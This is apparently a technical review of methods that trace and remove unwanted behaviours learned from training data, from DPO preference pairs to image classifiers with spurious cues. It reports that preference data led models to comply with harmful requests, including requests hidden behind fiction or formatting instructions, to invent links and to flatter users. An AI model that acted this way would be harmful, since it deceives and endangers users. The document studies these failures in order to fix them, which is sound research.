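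### Unwanted lessons in Dolci

The search found many pairs in Dolci in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. Some of these requests use a fictional setting as an excuse. On standard tests, models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO than before, as predicted. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO had made them more compliant in general.

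Searching by prompt found narrower problems. After DPO, the model included more links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects, and the researchers checked by hand and found that nearly all the links were invented. The model also praised users who asked meaningless but profound-sounding questions about physics. Goodfire's ordinary tests showed almost no change in flattery overall, although it had expected a general increase. Another cluster contained an odd genre of fan fiction that few people would think to test for.

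In each case, the researchers could read the pairs in the cluster that the prediction was based on. GPT-5-mini drafted a description of each cluster from examples, and a person then checked it.

### Removing the incentive

Bhalla and colleagues compare four interventions, most of them close to methods that other researchers had already proposed. To explain them, they use a known result about the model π* that earns the most reward r while staying close to the SFT model:

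π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

For example, suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give two equally good answers, but one contains links, and the raters' preference for links adds 1 to its reward. If β is 1, the trained model will give the answer with links e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as often as the other. To remove the incentive, an intervention has to bring this ratio back to 1.

Reward correction subtracts the concept's contribution directly:

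r′ = r − λs

The score s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and can be the activation of an SAE feature or the output of a probe. In the example, setting λs = 1 for the answer with links brings the ratio back to 1. With λs = 2, the ratio falls to 0.37 and the model avoids links, so this method can also teach the model the opposite of the preference in the data.

Data filtering removes the response pairs in which a concept, such as the presence of links, explains the rater's choice. In the remaining data, links no longer predict which response the rater chose, so training no longer rewards links. If the concept occupies only a few words, the developer can remove those tokens from training and keep the rest of the response.

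Steering during training adds the concept's direction to the model's activations, which pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour. The steered model is already likely to produce answers with links, so training changes its weights less to make those answers more likely. The developer switches off the steering after training.

Inoculation prompting achieves the same effect by adding an instruction, such as "add links", to the prompt during training. Because the instruction accounts for the links in the chosen response, the model has less reason to learn to add links unasked. The instruction is left out when the model is used.

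Let A(x, y) be the log-probability of a response with the steering or extra instruction, minus its log-probability without it. The researchers derive the following version of the DPO loss for these two methods:

−log σ(βΔ + λ[A(x, y⁺) − A(x, y⁻)])

At the start of training, Δ is zero, so without the extra term every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5 in the gradient. If the concept favours the chosen response and the extra term is 2, the weight drops to σ(−2) = 0.12. If it favours the rejected response by the same amount, the weight rises to σ(2) = 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which the rater rejected the response that the concept favours. This resembles giving more weight to the smaller groups in a dataset, but it doesn't require group labels.

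### Testing with planted traits

To test the interventions on known faults, the researchers planted five traits in Dolci: mentions of goblins, cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts so that they showed the trait. They also replaced the response pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts with pairs in which the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. After training on the goblin data, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions.

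All four interventions reduced the traits to some extent. Token filtering was less reliable for the four traits that affect a whole response. Token filtering can remove the word "goblin", but no particular word makes an answer overconfident. The researchers did not test filtering whole pairs here because doing so would have removed exactly the pairs they had planted.

In this test, the researchers already knew the traits and built a direction for each from separate examples written with and without it, rather than using SAE features. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the interventions than for the search. Goodfire says in its web summary that its pipeline also identified the goblins, but this test is not evidence for that because the researchers built the goblin direction from labelled examples.

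### Formatting and lost safeguards

DPO on the original Dolci data makes a model use more bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and long dashes. A computer can count these exactly, which makes them useful for comparing methods. The researchers measured recovery, the share of this increase that an intervention removes. If the SFT model used bold type in 10% of answers and ordinary DPO raised this to 50%, an intervention that brought the rate down to 20% would have a recovery of (50 − 20) / (50 − 10) = 75%.

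Token filtering and reward correction worked best overall and mostly preserved accuracy on OLMES, a suite of capability tests. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. The equation for π* lets a developer remove one concept without affecting the rest only if the concepts are independent, and formatting habits are not independent of each other.

SAE features affected the other kinds of formatting less than most alternatives did, but they also removed less of the target. The researchers think the cause is feature splitting, which also limits ablation. For example, an SAE may have separate features for bold type in different contexts.

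To address the lost safeguards, the researchers tried the interventions on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward correction fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Filtering can stop a model from learning from bad pairs but cannot add a signal that the remaining pairs lack. The researchers left inoculation prompting out of these results because it did not consistently help.

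Steering towards refusal on the chosen responses worked poorly. The trained models also responded less to the refusal direction, possibly because the data rewarded compliance and the models learned to comply despite the steering. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better. The steering then accounted for the refusals in those responses, so training did less to teach the model to avoid refusing.

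### Behaviours that remained

The narrower behaviours were harder to remove. Even the best intervention reduced the invented links only partway to the level before DPO, though this reduction was statistically significant. The reductions in fan fiction, flattery about physics, and the model's ability to recognise which benchmark a question comes from were not significant.

One reason may be that a behaviour can have sources besides a small cluster. The researchers removed the fan fiction examples from the DPO data by searching for typical phrases, but the model still became more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of these stories in the SFT data. If a model has already learned a behaviour, DPO on related stories may strengthen it even after the fan fiction examples are removed.

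The SFT model also scored high on general tests of flattery, and DPO changed little. Strengthening the correction brought flattery back to about the SFT level but no lower, and a very strong correction reduced accuracy. By contrast, reward correction easily made the model more playful, though it reduced accuracy somewhat. The researchers conclude that an intervention needs enough examples that clearly separate the concept from others.

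### Tracing a behaviour back to training pairs

A developer who has already seen a bad behaviour can start from it and search for the training data that caused it. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave a harmful response 7.6% of the time after DPO and almost never before.

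Nobody had deliberately put this behaviour in the data. The 378,341 preference pairs were generated automatically. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The best answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response.

Xiao and Aranguri's probe is a single dense direction, not an SAE feature. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the DPO model complied, and only with the formatting instruction. For each one, they fed the complying response and a refusal through the SFT model, averaged the activations over the tokens, and took the difference. The probe v is the average of these 150 differences. They scored each training pair d by

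score(d) = cos(v, ā(y⁺) − ā(y⁻))

where ā is the average activation vector of a response, also in the SFT model. A high score means that the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the harmful responses differ from refusals.

The highest-ranked pairs looked mislabelled. Most contained harmful or explicit requests with detailed instructions, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers either removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their two responses, then repeated DPO from the SFT model. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS, a method that compares gradients, and with GPT-5-mini, which judged how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with unchanged data.

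| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping them instead reduced harmful responses by 78%. The other two methods did better with only 3,000 pairs removed, and the gradient method did much better with 12,000 swapped.

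The results for random pairs are a reason for caution about smaller differences. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave 8.18% and removing 30,000 gave 6.67%, although removing random pairs should have little effect. The probe's lead over the judge at 30,000 removed pairs is only 0.75 points. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful responses by 35%, so part of the 78% reduction may come from disrupting the preference data in general. At 12,000 swaps, the probe did worse than random choice.

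Removing pairs did not noticeably affect performance on mathematics or instruction following. Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to 68.2%, and random swaps had nearly the same effect.

The researchers also checked which of the 20 language models had written an unusually large share of the chosen responses in the top 3,000 pairs. They then dropped every pair with a response from the four most overrepresented models. This reduced harmful responses by 84–85%, the largest reduction of all, when they ranked pairs with a variant of the probe that keeps the 150 differences separate and takes the highest similarity to any of them. With the averaged probe, which led to a different set of four models, the reduction was 69%. Dropping models is also much less targeted. If all 20 had contributed equally, it would remove 1 − (16/20 × 15/19) = 37% of the pairs,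 or about 139,000.

### What the ranking costs

Ranking all the pairs with the probe took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. The $30 and $320 exclude the cost of finding the 150 requests that both the probe and the gradient method used. To find them, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, from two models, and scored all 3.2 million responses with GPT-5-mini. The judge only had to score the roughly 757,000 responses in the training data, so for a single search the probe as built was not the cheapest method. A developer could probably find 150 suitable requests with far fewer attempts.

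The probe also needs a model that already shows the behaviour, so someone has to run DPO once and notice the problem. Xiao and Aranguri suggest finding problems automatically by comparing the changes in a model's answers with the training pairs and clustering the similarities. They report in their paper that this surfaced the behaviour they studied. But in Goodfire's web version of *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, they write that they first noticed the behaviour through the unusual format of some prompts, and that clustering alone might not have found it again.

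### Ranking by influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect such cheap rankings to influence functions, an older way of estimating how a training example affects a model. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal and colleagues replace that loss with the activation of a concept, which can be a probe or an SAE feature:

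influence(z) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f(x) = v · a(x) is the concept's activation on a test input x, L(z) is the loss on training example z, and the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and approximating and inverting it takes a lot of compute for a large model.

Ignoring H and the other terms that depend on the weights leaves a much simpler score, approximately proportional to

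v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is now the training prompt, y the training response and y′ the response the model would have given. Xiao and Aranguri's score has nearly the same form, with the rejected response in place of y′. Leaving out y′ altogether gives the cheapest version, the vector filter. The table shows the time to score 1,000 examples, without the time needed to prepare H.

| Method | Seconds |
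|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Difference from the model's own response | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The researchers fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half of the examples were flawed, such as bad medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. Such data can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model rate the answers. Concept Influence reduced the harmful views most on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute did about as well as influence functions when the flawed data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. A wrong calculation doesn't look malicious, so the activations it produces may have little in common with the concept, even if training on it has a harmful effect.

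On real conversations from the OpenAssistant project, the filter that needed the least compute did best. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its harmfulness score from 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training only on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a harmfulness score of 0.8. Harmfulness was low even without filtering, so this is a modest test of safety.

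The researchers in this study used SAE features differently, to group the training examples and explain the rankings. For one violent answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms and tax relief, which matched incidental wording, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about criminality and conspiracy theories. Removing the groups ranked highest by Concept Influence also changed the model's behaviour more than removing those ranked highest by influence functions.

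### Independent evidence

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, its commercial platform for developing models, so it has an interest in favourable results. The three studies also share researchers. Aranguri, who works at Goodfire, and Matthew Kowal, the first author of *Concept Influence*, are both co-authors of Bhalla and colleagues' paper. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

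Movva and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Meta provide more independent support. When they relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, they measured a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance. This agrees with Xiao and Aranguri's results for swapping, although Movva and colleagues used data rated by people and found the examples through SAE features. Their work does not test Goodfire's reward correction or its predictions of what DPO will change.

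Reproducing the R² of 0.9 also requires choosing between conflicting descriptions of the SAE. In the main text of their paper, Bhalla and colleagues place it at layer 24 and say they trained it on chatbot conversations and web pages from FineWeb. In the appendix, they place it at layer 20 and name the Pile instead of FineWeb.

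## Rebalancing the data compared with removing features

Unlike the repairs described so far, which start from a feature, rebalancing adjusts the balance between groups in the training data. If half of the waterbirds in the training set were on land and half of the landbirds on water, a classifier would gain nothing from using the background to predict the label. Researchers can approximate this balance in several ways without taking new photographs, but all of them need at least a few examples of every group.

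### Weighting, discarding and retraining

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so the largest groups dominate. Group reweighting averages the loss within each group first and then across the groups:

L = (1/G) Σ_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ, with the inner sum over the examples i in group g

Compared with ordinary training, rebalancing the groups multiplies the loss ℓᵢ on each example i by N/(G n_g), where N is the total number of examples, G is the number of groups, and n_g is the size of the example's group g. In Waterbirds, an image of a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4, and an image of a landbird on land gets 4,795 / (4 × 3,498) = 0.34. Under these weights, a rule that looks only at the background is right half the time, no better than guessing.

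The weights can lose their effect in a large network that memorises the exceptions. Once the loss on the 56 waterbirds on land is close to zero, 21 times that loss is also close to zero, so further training on these birds changes the network very little.

Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this keeps 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, or 4.7%. The discarded images include 3,442 of landbirds on land, which also contained information about what landbirds look like. Even so, Idrissi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that such methods compete with more elaborate ones.

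Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, sets the weights by how badly the model does on each group, not by the group's size. It looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss in group g, and the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. Switching abruptly between groups would make training unstable, so the usual algorithm shifts the weights gradually:

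q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.6 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. With a step size η of 1, which is large but keeps the example simple, the new weights are 0.13, 0.21, 0.52 and 0.14. The network then takes a training step on the weighted loss, and the weights change again.

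Group DRO is sensitive to noisy examples in small groups early in training, so *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the group weights equal for the first few passes through the data. Memorisation also remains a problem.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the baseline in Ahsan and colleagues' experiments, needs fewer resources. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced it in *Last layer re-training is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations*. They train a network normally, then retrain only its last layer on a small set with equally large groups, which works if the frozen layers already represent the bird. The images in this set should preferably be new to the network. The set's size still depends on the smallest group, since every other group has to shrink to match.

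### Inferring the groups

All of these methods require someone to label the background of each image. To avoid this, a researcher can guess the groups from how a trained model behaves. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, trains one model normally, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first model relies on the background, most of those examples should be birds on an unexpected background.

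Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use distances between activations instead. They compute the average activation vector of each class and flag every example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own. If a waterbird pictured on land is closer to the landbird average, the background is probably the reason. Within each class, they average the flagged examples and the others separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages to estimate what the class average would be if both backgrounds were equally common.

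They then learn one scaling factor per neuron that moves all examples of a class towards the class's midpoint. A neuron for the background has different values in the two parts of the class, so its factor shrinks towards zero, while a neuron for the bird keeps most of its variation between classes. Finally, they combine this feature removal with rebalancing by retraining the last layer on the rescaled activations, sampling equally from flagged and unflagged examples.

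The flagging works only if the cue is strong enough. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the cue is B times as strong as the intended property and matches the label with probability ρ. The distances separate the groups if

(2ρ − 1) B² > 1

For the method to find the groups, a cue that matches the label 95% of the time has to be at least 1.05 times as strong as the intended property, and a cue that matches 75% of the time has to be at least 1.41 times as strong. A weaker cue can still cause errors. Mislabelled images may also lie closer to the other class, so the method can mistake them for exceptions.

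The table gives results in percent for both image datasets, as Li and colleagues report them. Ordinary training is the baseline.

| Method | Group labels | What it retrains | Waterbirds, worst group | Average | CelebA, worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | – | 72.6 | 97.3 | 47.2 | 95.6 |
| JTT | Validation set | Whole network | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
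| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | Whole network | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| DFR | Validation set | Last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| *Let Samples Speak* | None | Scaling factors and last layer | 91.1 | 95.7 | 84.3 | 88.7 |

Li and colleagues list JTT as needing no group labels, but the table follows Vitry and colleagues, who list it as using them for validation. Their own method comes within two points of DFR on Waterbirds and within five points of Group DRO on CelebA. However, they used validation images to learn the scaling factors. Sagawa and colleagues had placed the birds in the Waterbirds validation set on both backgrounds equally often, so that set contains far more exceptions than the training set. The method may need validation images that include such exceptions, though it doesn't need them to be labeled.

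Small differences in this table mean little. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% here, but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.6%, a figure taken from an independent benchmark. This 12.8-point difference is larger than the differences between most of the methods.

### Keeping a tenth of the data

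Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, infer which examples are exceptions and then train an ordinary classifier on a small selection. They first train a model that is meant to rely on the cue. After each pass through the data, they give each example the weight

exp(−ℓᵢ / median loss)

The first model's training gives more weight to examples it already gets right, which are mostly those where cue and label agree, because the cue is easy to learn. The method then freezes this model and trains a second one, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's outputs. Where the cue already explains the label, the second model has little left to learn, so it has to rely mainly on other properties.

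An example's average loss in the first model measures how badly the cue predicts its label. Its average loss in the second model measures how hard the intended property is to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi select the examples with a high loss in the first model, then fill the remaining places with a mix of easy and hard examples. For Waterbirds, a tenth of the data is about 480 images. The training set has 240 birds on the unexpected background, so a perfect selection would include all of them and an equal number of typical images.

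The table compares worst-group accuracy in percent on Waterbirds, coloured digits and two other photograph collections, MetaShift and UrbanCars-B.

| Training examples | Group labels | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, classes balanced | No | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| All, groups balanced | Yes | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Random 10% | No | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
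| 10% with the largest early errors | No | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Random 10%, groups balanced | Yes | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | No | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

Training on the selected tenth beat training on all the data with balanced groups on every dataset, although by only about two points on Waterbirds and coloured digits. Selecting the examples with the largest early errors worked well on Waterbirds but badly on the two other photograph collections. Errors are therefore an unreliable sign of group membership, and a method that infers groups correctly on one dataset may not on another.

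Training on the selected data gave lower average accuracy than class-balanced training on all the data: 92.8% instead of 98.0% on Waterbirds, and 85.0% instead of 87.3% on MetaShift. The selection also requires training two models to score the examples before training the final classifier, though anyone who trains many models on the same data can reuse it.

### Two ways to lower the same error

A formula from Park and colleagues shows how the two kinds of repair are related. Under simplifying assumptions, the error rate in the worst group is

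Φ((s − c) / 2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance c is how far the intended property moves the classifier's score, and s is how far the cue moves it, both in standard deviations. Each distance is the product of how closely the classifier's weights align with a direction in the activations and how far apart the groups lie along that direction.

Rebalancing trains the classifier to align its weights less with the cue, while feature removal moves the groups closer together along the cue's direction. Both reduce s. With c = 4 and s = 2, the classifier misclassifies Φ(−1) = 15.9% of the exceptions and Φ(−3) = 0.1% of the typical examples. If s falls to zero, both error rates become 2.3%. The classifier then does slightly worse on typical examples, which is one reason average accuracy often falls when worst-group accuracy rises.

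### When a group is missing

The biased set of biographies contains no male nurses, so n_g is zero for that group and the reweighting formula divides by zero. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no data, and Group DRO would have no loss from male nurses to upweight. Methods that infer the groups also fail, because the data has no male nurses for them to find. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for this situation.

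Park and colleagues tested a milder case with coloured digits, in which the training data lacked one of the four combinations of label and colour. Worst-group accuracy was 16.3% with resampling, 44.1% with Group DRO and 59.6% with their own method, SCER. SCER adds a penalty to Group DRO that discourages the classifier from using the direction between the average activations of the two colours. SCER could still estimate that direction because one class contained both colours.

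If both exceptional groups are missing, as in the biographies, the labelled data contain no such direction, and the only way left to rebalance is to create examples. With text, one could swap the pronouns in a nurse's biography, if one already knows that gender is the cue. For images, Bender and colleagues developed Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which uses a generative model to alter an image until the classifier's prediction changes. A person or an unbiased model then checks whether the true class has also changed. If only the background has changed, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. This can fill an empty group, but it requires a generator that can make realistic changes.

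### When removal has nothing to remove

Feature removal fails if the cue has no feature of its own, as with gender in Vitry and colleagues' experiment on CelebA, or if nobody recognises the feature, as is likely with traces of JPEG compression. Rebalancing doesn't require a separate feature or knowing how the network represents the cue. For example, a developer could read the compression setting from each image file and weight the groups accordingly.

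Removing a feature can also cause problems when a classifier has many classes. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a spurious cue for one class can be a legitimate part of another. Water is irrelevant to whether a bird is a waterbird, but a classifier that also has a class for lakes needs it. Projecting water out of every activation vector would make the classifier worse at recognizing lakes. Group weights avoid this because a developer can balance water and land among the bird images without changing the weights of the lake images.

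### Direct comparisons

Few researchers have tested both kinds of repair on the same data and network. The table collects the results from those who have. The biography results come from Marks and colleagues, and the three Waterbirds comparisons come from Darbinyan and colleagues, Ahsan and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, in that order. All the Waterbirds networks are ResNet-50s, but their training differs, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

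| Data | Repair | Labels for the cue | Worst group | Average | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SAE features ablated, probe retrained | None | 89.0% | 93.1% | SAEs and judging 67 features |
| Biographies | Probe trained on balanced set | Needed to build the set | 91.9% | 93.0% | Collecting balanced data |
| Waterbirds (Darbinyan) | Bird and background separated | All training images | 81.7% | 93.9% | Training an autoencoder |
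| Waterbirds (Darbinyan) | Balanced backgrounds | Needed to build the set | 82.9% | 92.3% | Collecting balanced data |
| Waterbirds (Ahsan) | SAE features muted | 100 images | 83.3% | – | Training an SAE |
| Waterbirds (Ahsan) | DFR | 100 images | 78.4% | – | Retraining the last layer |
| Waterbirds (Li) | Neurons rescaled | None | 87.9% | – | About 2 seconds of training |
| Waterbirds (Li) | Inferred groups resampled | None | 86.9% | – | About 1 second of training |
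| Waterbirds (Li) | Both | None | 91.4% | 95.7% | About 2 seconds of training |

In the first two comparisons, feature removal comes close to the upper reference set by balanced data. Muting SAE features does better than DFR with 100 labels, but this advantage shrinks or reverses with more labels.

Li and colleagues' experiment is the cleanest test because it changes one part at a time. Without either repair, worst-group accuracy was 72.6%. Rescaling the neurons and resampling the inferred groups each added about 15 points, and using both added almost 19. The two parts therefore overlap but do not fully replace each other. The times exclude training the original network and computing its activations. (The average of 95.7% comes from the main experiment, where worst-group accuracy over ten runs was 91.1%.)

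Delzer and Bender ran a broader comparison on images, with little data and very strong correlations. They compared DFR and Group DRO with CFKD and with two methods that represent the cue as a direction in the activations. The first projects the direction out of the activations, and the second penalises the classifier for being sensitive to it. Both methods find the direction by comparing examples with and without the cue within a single class.

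The researchers conclude that the methods based on explanations of the model generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and that CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD works by adding examples to the small groups, which is a form of rebalancing, so this result doesn't clearly favor feature removal. Bender also helped develop CFKD. The researchers also applied Group DRO to a network that already relied on the cue, although people normally use it from the start of training.

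Rebalancing the data and removing features both involve settings, such as the step size in Group DRO or the number of features to ablate. The natural way to choose them is by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, but if that set has the same correlation as the training data, it contains few exceptions. If the smallest group has ten images, a single image changes that group's measured accuracy by 10 points. Delzer and Bender found that this made their choice of settings unreliable.

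None of these studies compares SHIFT with reweighting or Group DRO on a language model. The fully biased biographies can't be used for this comparison because they include no male nurses or female professors to upweight. A set with 5% male nurses and female professors would let all the methods use the same data, and varying the percentage would show how many of these exceptions rebalancing needs before it works better than ablation.

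### A second cue

Balancing the data for one cue can strengthen another. Suppose that 90 of 100 nurses are women and 90 of 100 professors are men. Half of the female nurses, half of the male professors and all ten male nurses have biographies in the first person, but none of the ten female professors do. The first person is then a weak cue, appearing in 55% of the nurses' biographies and 45% of the professors'. Reweighting the data to give men and women equal influence in each profession changes these shares to 75% and 25%. A rule that predicts "nurse" for first-person biographies and "professor" for the rest would now be right 75% of the time instead of 55%.

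Such accidents are likely when a group is small, because reweighting magnifies whatever its members happen to have in common. Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, where reducing one shortcut amplified others.

A developer who knows both cues can balance them together, but two classes and two cues with two values each make eight groups. If each cue matches the label in 95% of the images and the cues are otherwise independent, only about three of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set (0.25%) would match the label on neither cue. Subsampling every group to that size would leave roughly 24 images in total.

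Feature removal scales better in this respect, because a person can reject the features for both cues without examples of each combination. But it has the same weakness as rebalancing if one cue goes unnoticed. After gender is ablated, retraining on the biased set can increase the weight on any other cue that still predicts the label. This is probably why disabling some features made the bias worse in Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' abuse task. SHIFT's main experiment does not test this, because it had only one planted cue.

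CivilComments offers some evidence from real data with several cues. The task is to recognise toxic comments, and the cues are mentions of eight identities, including women, Muslims and Black people. Li and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% for ordinary training, 69.9% for Group DRO, 70.1% for DFR and 79.5% for their own method, which uses no identity labels. One possible reason for its lead is that a comment can mention several identities, which makes it hard to divide the data into separate groups. Park and colleagues report 73.3% for simple resampling on the same dataset, so the lead over rebalancing may be smaller than it looks.

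*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) claims that CFKD can deal with multiple cues at once because it generates several different changes for each image. Delzer and Bender agree that this should work in theory, but their own experiments include only one cue at a time.

### New data and new tasks

Rebalancing becomes less effective as the correlation in the training data gets stronger, well before any group is empty. Park and colleagues increased the share of examples in a coloured-digit dataset in which colour and label agree. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

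| Method | 80% agree | 95% agree | 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Resampling | 72.2 | 70.7 | 45.4 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 70.7 | 38.7 |
| SCER | 73.6 | 72.8 | 56.0 |

SCER's penalty makes little difference when the cue matches the label in 80% of training examples, but it adds 17 points to Group DRO when the cue matches in 99%. Acting on the cue's direction therefore helps most when there are too few exceptions for weighting alone to work.

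Rebalancing happens entirely during training, so the finished classifier does not have to detect the cue. Ablation happens each time the model runs and works only if the feature is active when the cue is present. If a gender feature were active only on English text, like the living-room feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the classifier could still use gender on French biographies after the feature was ablated.

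However, rebalancing can repair the classifier without removing the cue from the layers below it. On CelebA, *BiasFlow* (2026) found that those layers supported a worst-group accuracy of 40.7% after training with Group DRO, compared with 64.1% when training also included a penalty on the layers themselves. If someone reuses the network for another task, a new classifier could pick up the cue again. Tests of transfer to recognising smiles gave mixed results, partly because some new tasks benefit from the information that the penalty suppresses.

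There is also limited evidence that removing features helps on data from a different source. For example, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured a gain on web pages, but they used a small network without an SAE.

### Using features as group labels

An SAE can also help with rebalancing by supplying the missing group labels. For example, a researcher can find a feature for land backgrounds, label every image in which it is active, and reweight the resulting groups. The model needs no ablation when it runs, so a feature that misses part of the cue does harm only if it causes images to be mislabeled.

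However, labels must be accurate when a group is small. Suppose the feature classifies 95% of backgrounds correctly. Among the waterbirds, it labels 53 of the 56 land backgrounds as land, but also 5% of the 1,057 water backgrounds, which is another 53. Half of the images in the "waterbirds on land" group then have water backgrounds. Reweighting still helps because it raises the true exceptions' share of the total weight on waterbirds from 5% to about 25%, but a balanced set would give them 50%. With 99% accuracy, only about 16% of the images in the group would be mislabeled.

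The closest existing test uses heat maps instead of SAE features. Delzer and Bender mapped which parts of each image contributed to the classifier's output, grouped images with similar maps, and looked for groups in which the classifier relied on the cue. They used the resulting labels for DFR, Group DRO and the methods that need a direction for the cue. The grouping worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups, which are the cases where labels would help most.

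Park and colleagues also tested group labels from another source, the EIIL algorithm, on coloured digits. EIIL infers groups from a trained model's behaviour, and these matched the true groups more than 95% of the time. With these labels, group DRO reached an average accuracy of 68.2% and SCER reached 72.6%, but results varied by 5 to 7 percentage points between runs. The training data were only moderately biased, so the smallest group was not as small as in Waterbirds.

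No study described here uses SAE features to label groups and then rebalance a classifier's training data. The nearest equivalent is filtering preference pairs by feature. Labelling and rebalancing this way could help even when a classifier's training set is fully biased. A researcher who has found a gender feature could use it to pick out men's biographies that mention nursing from a large unlabelled collection, then have a person check their professions. A few dozen confirmed male nurses and as many female professors would be enough to try retraining the last layer.
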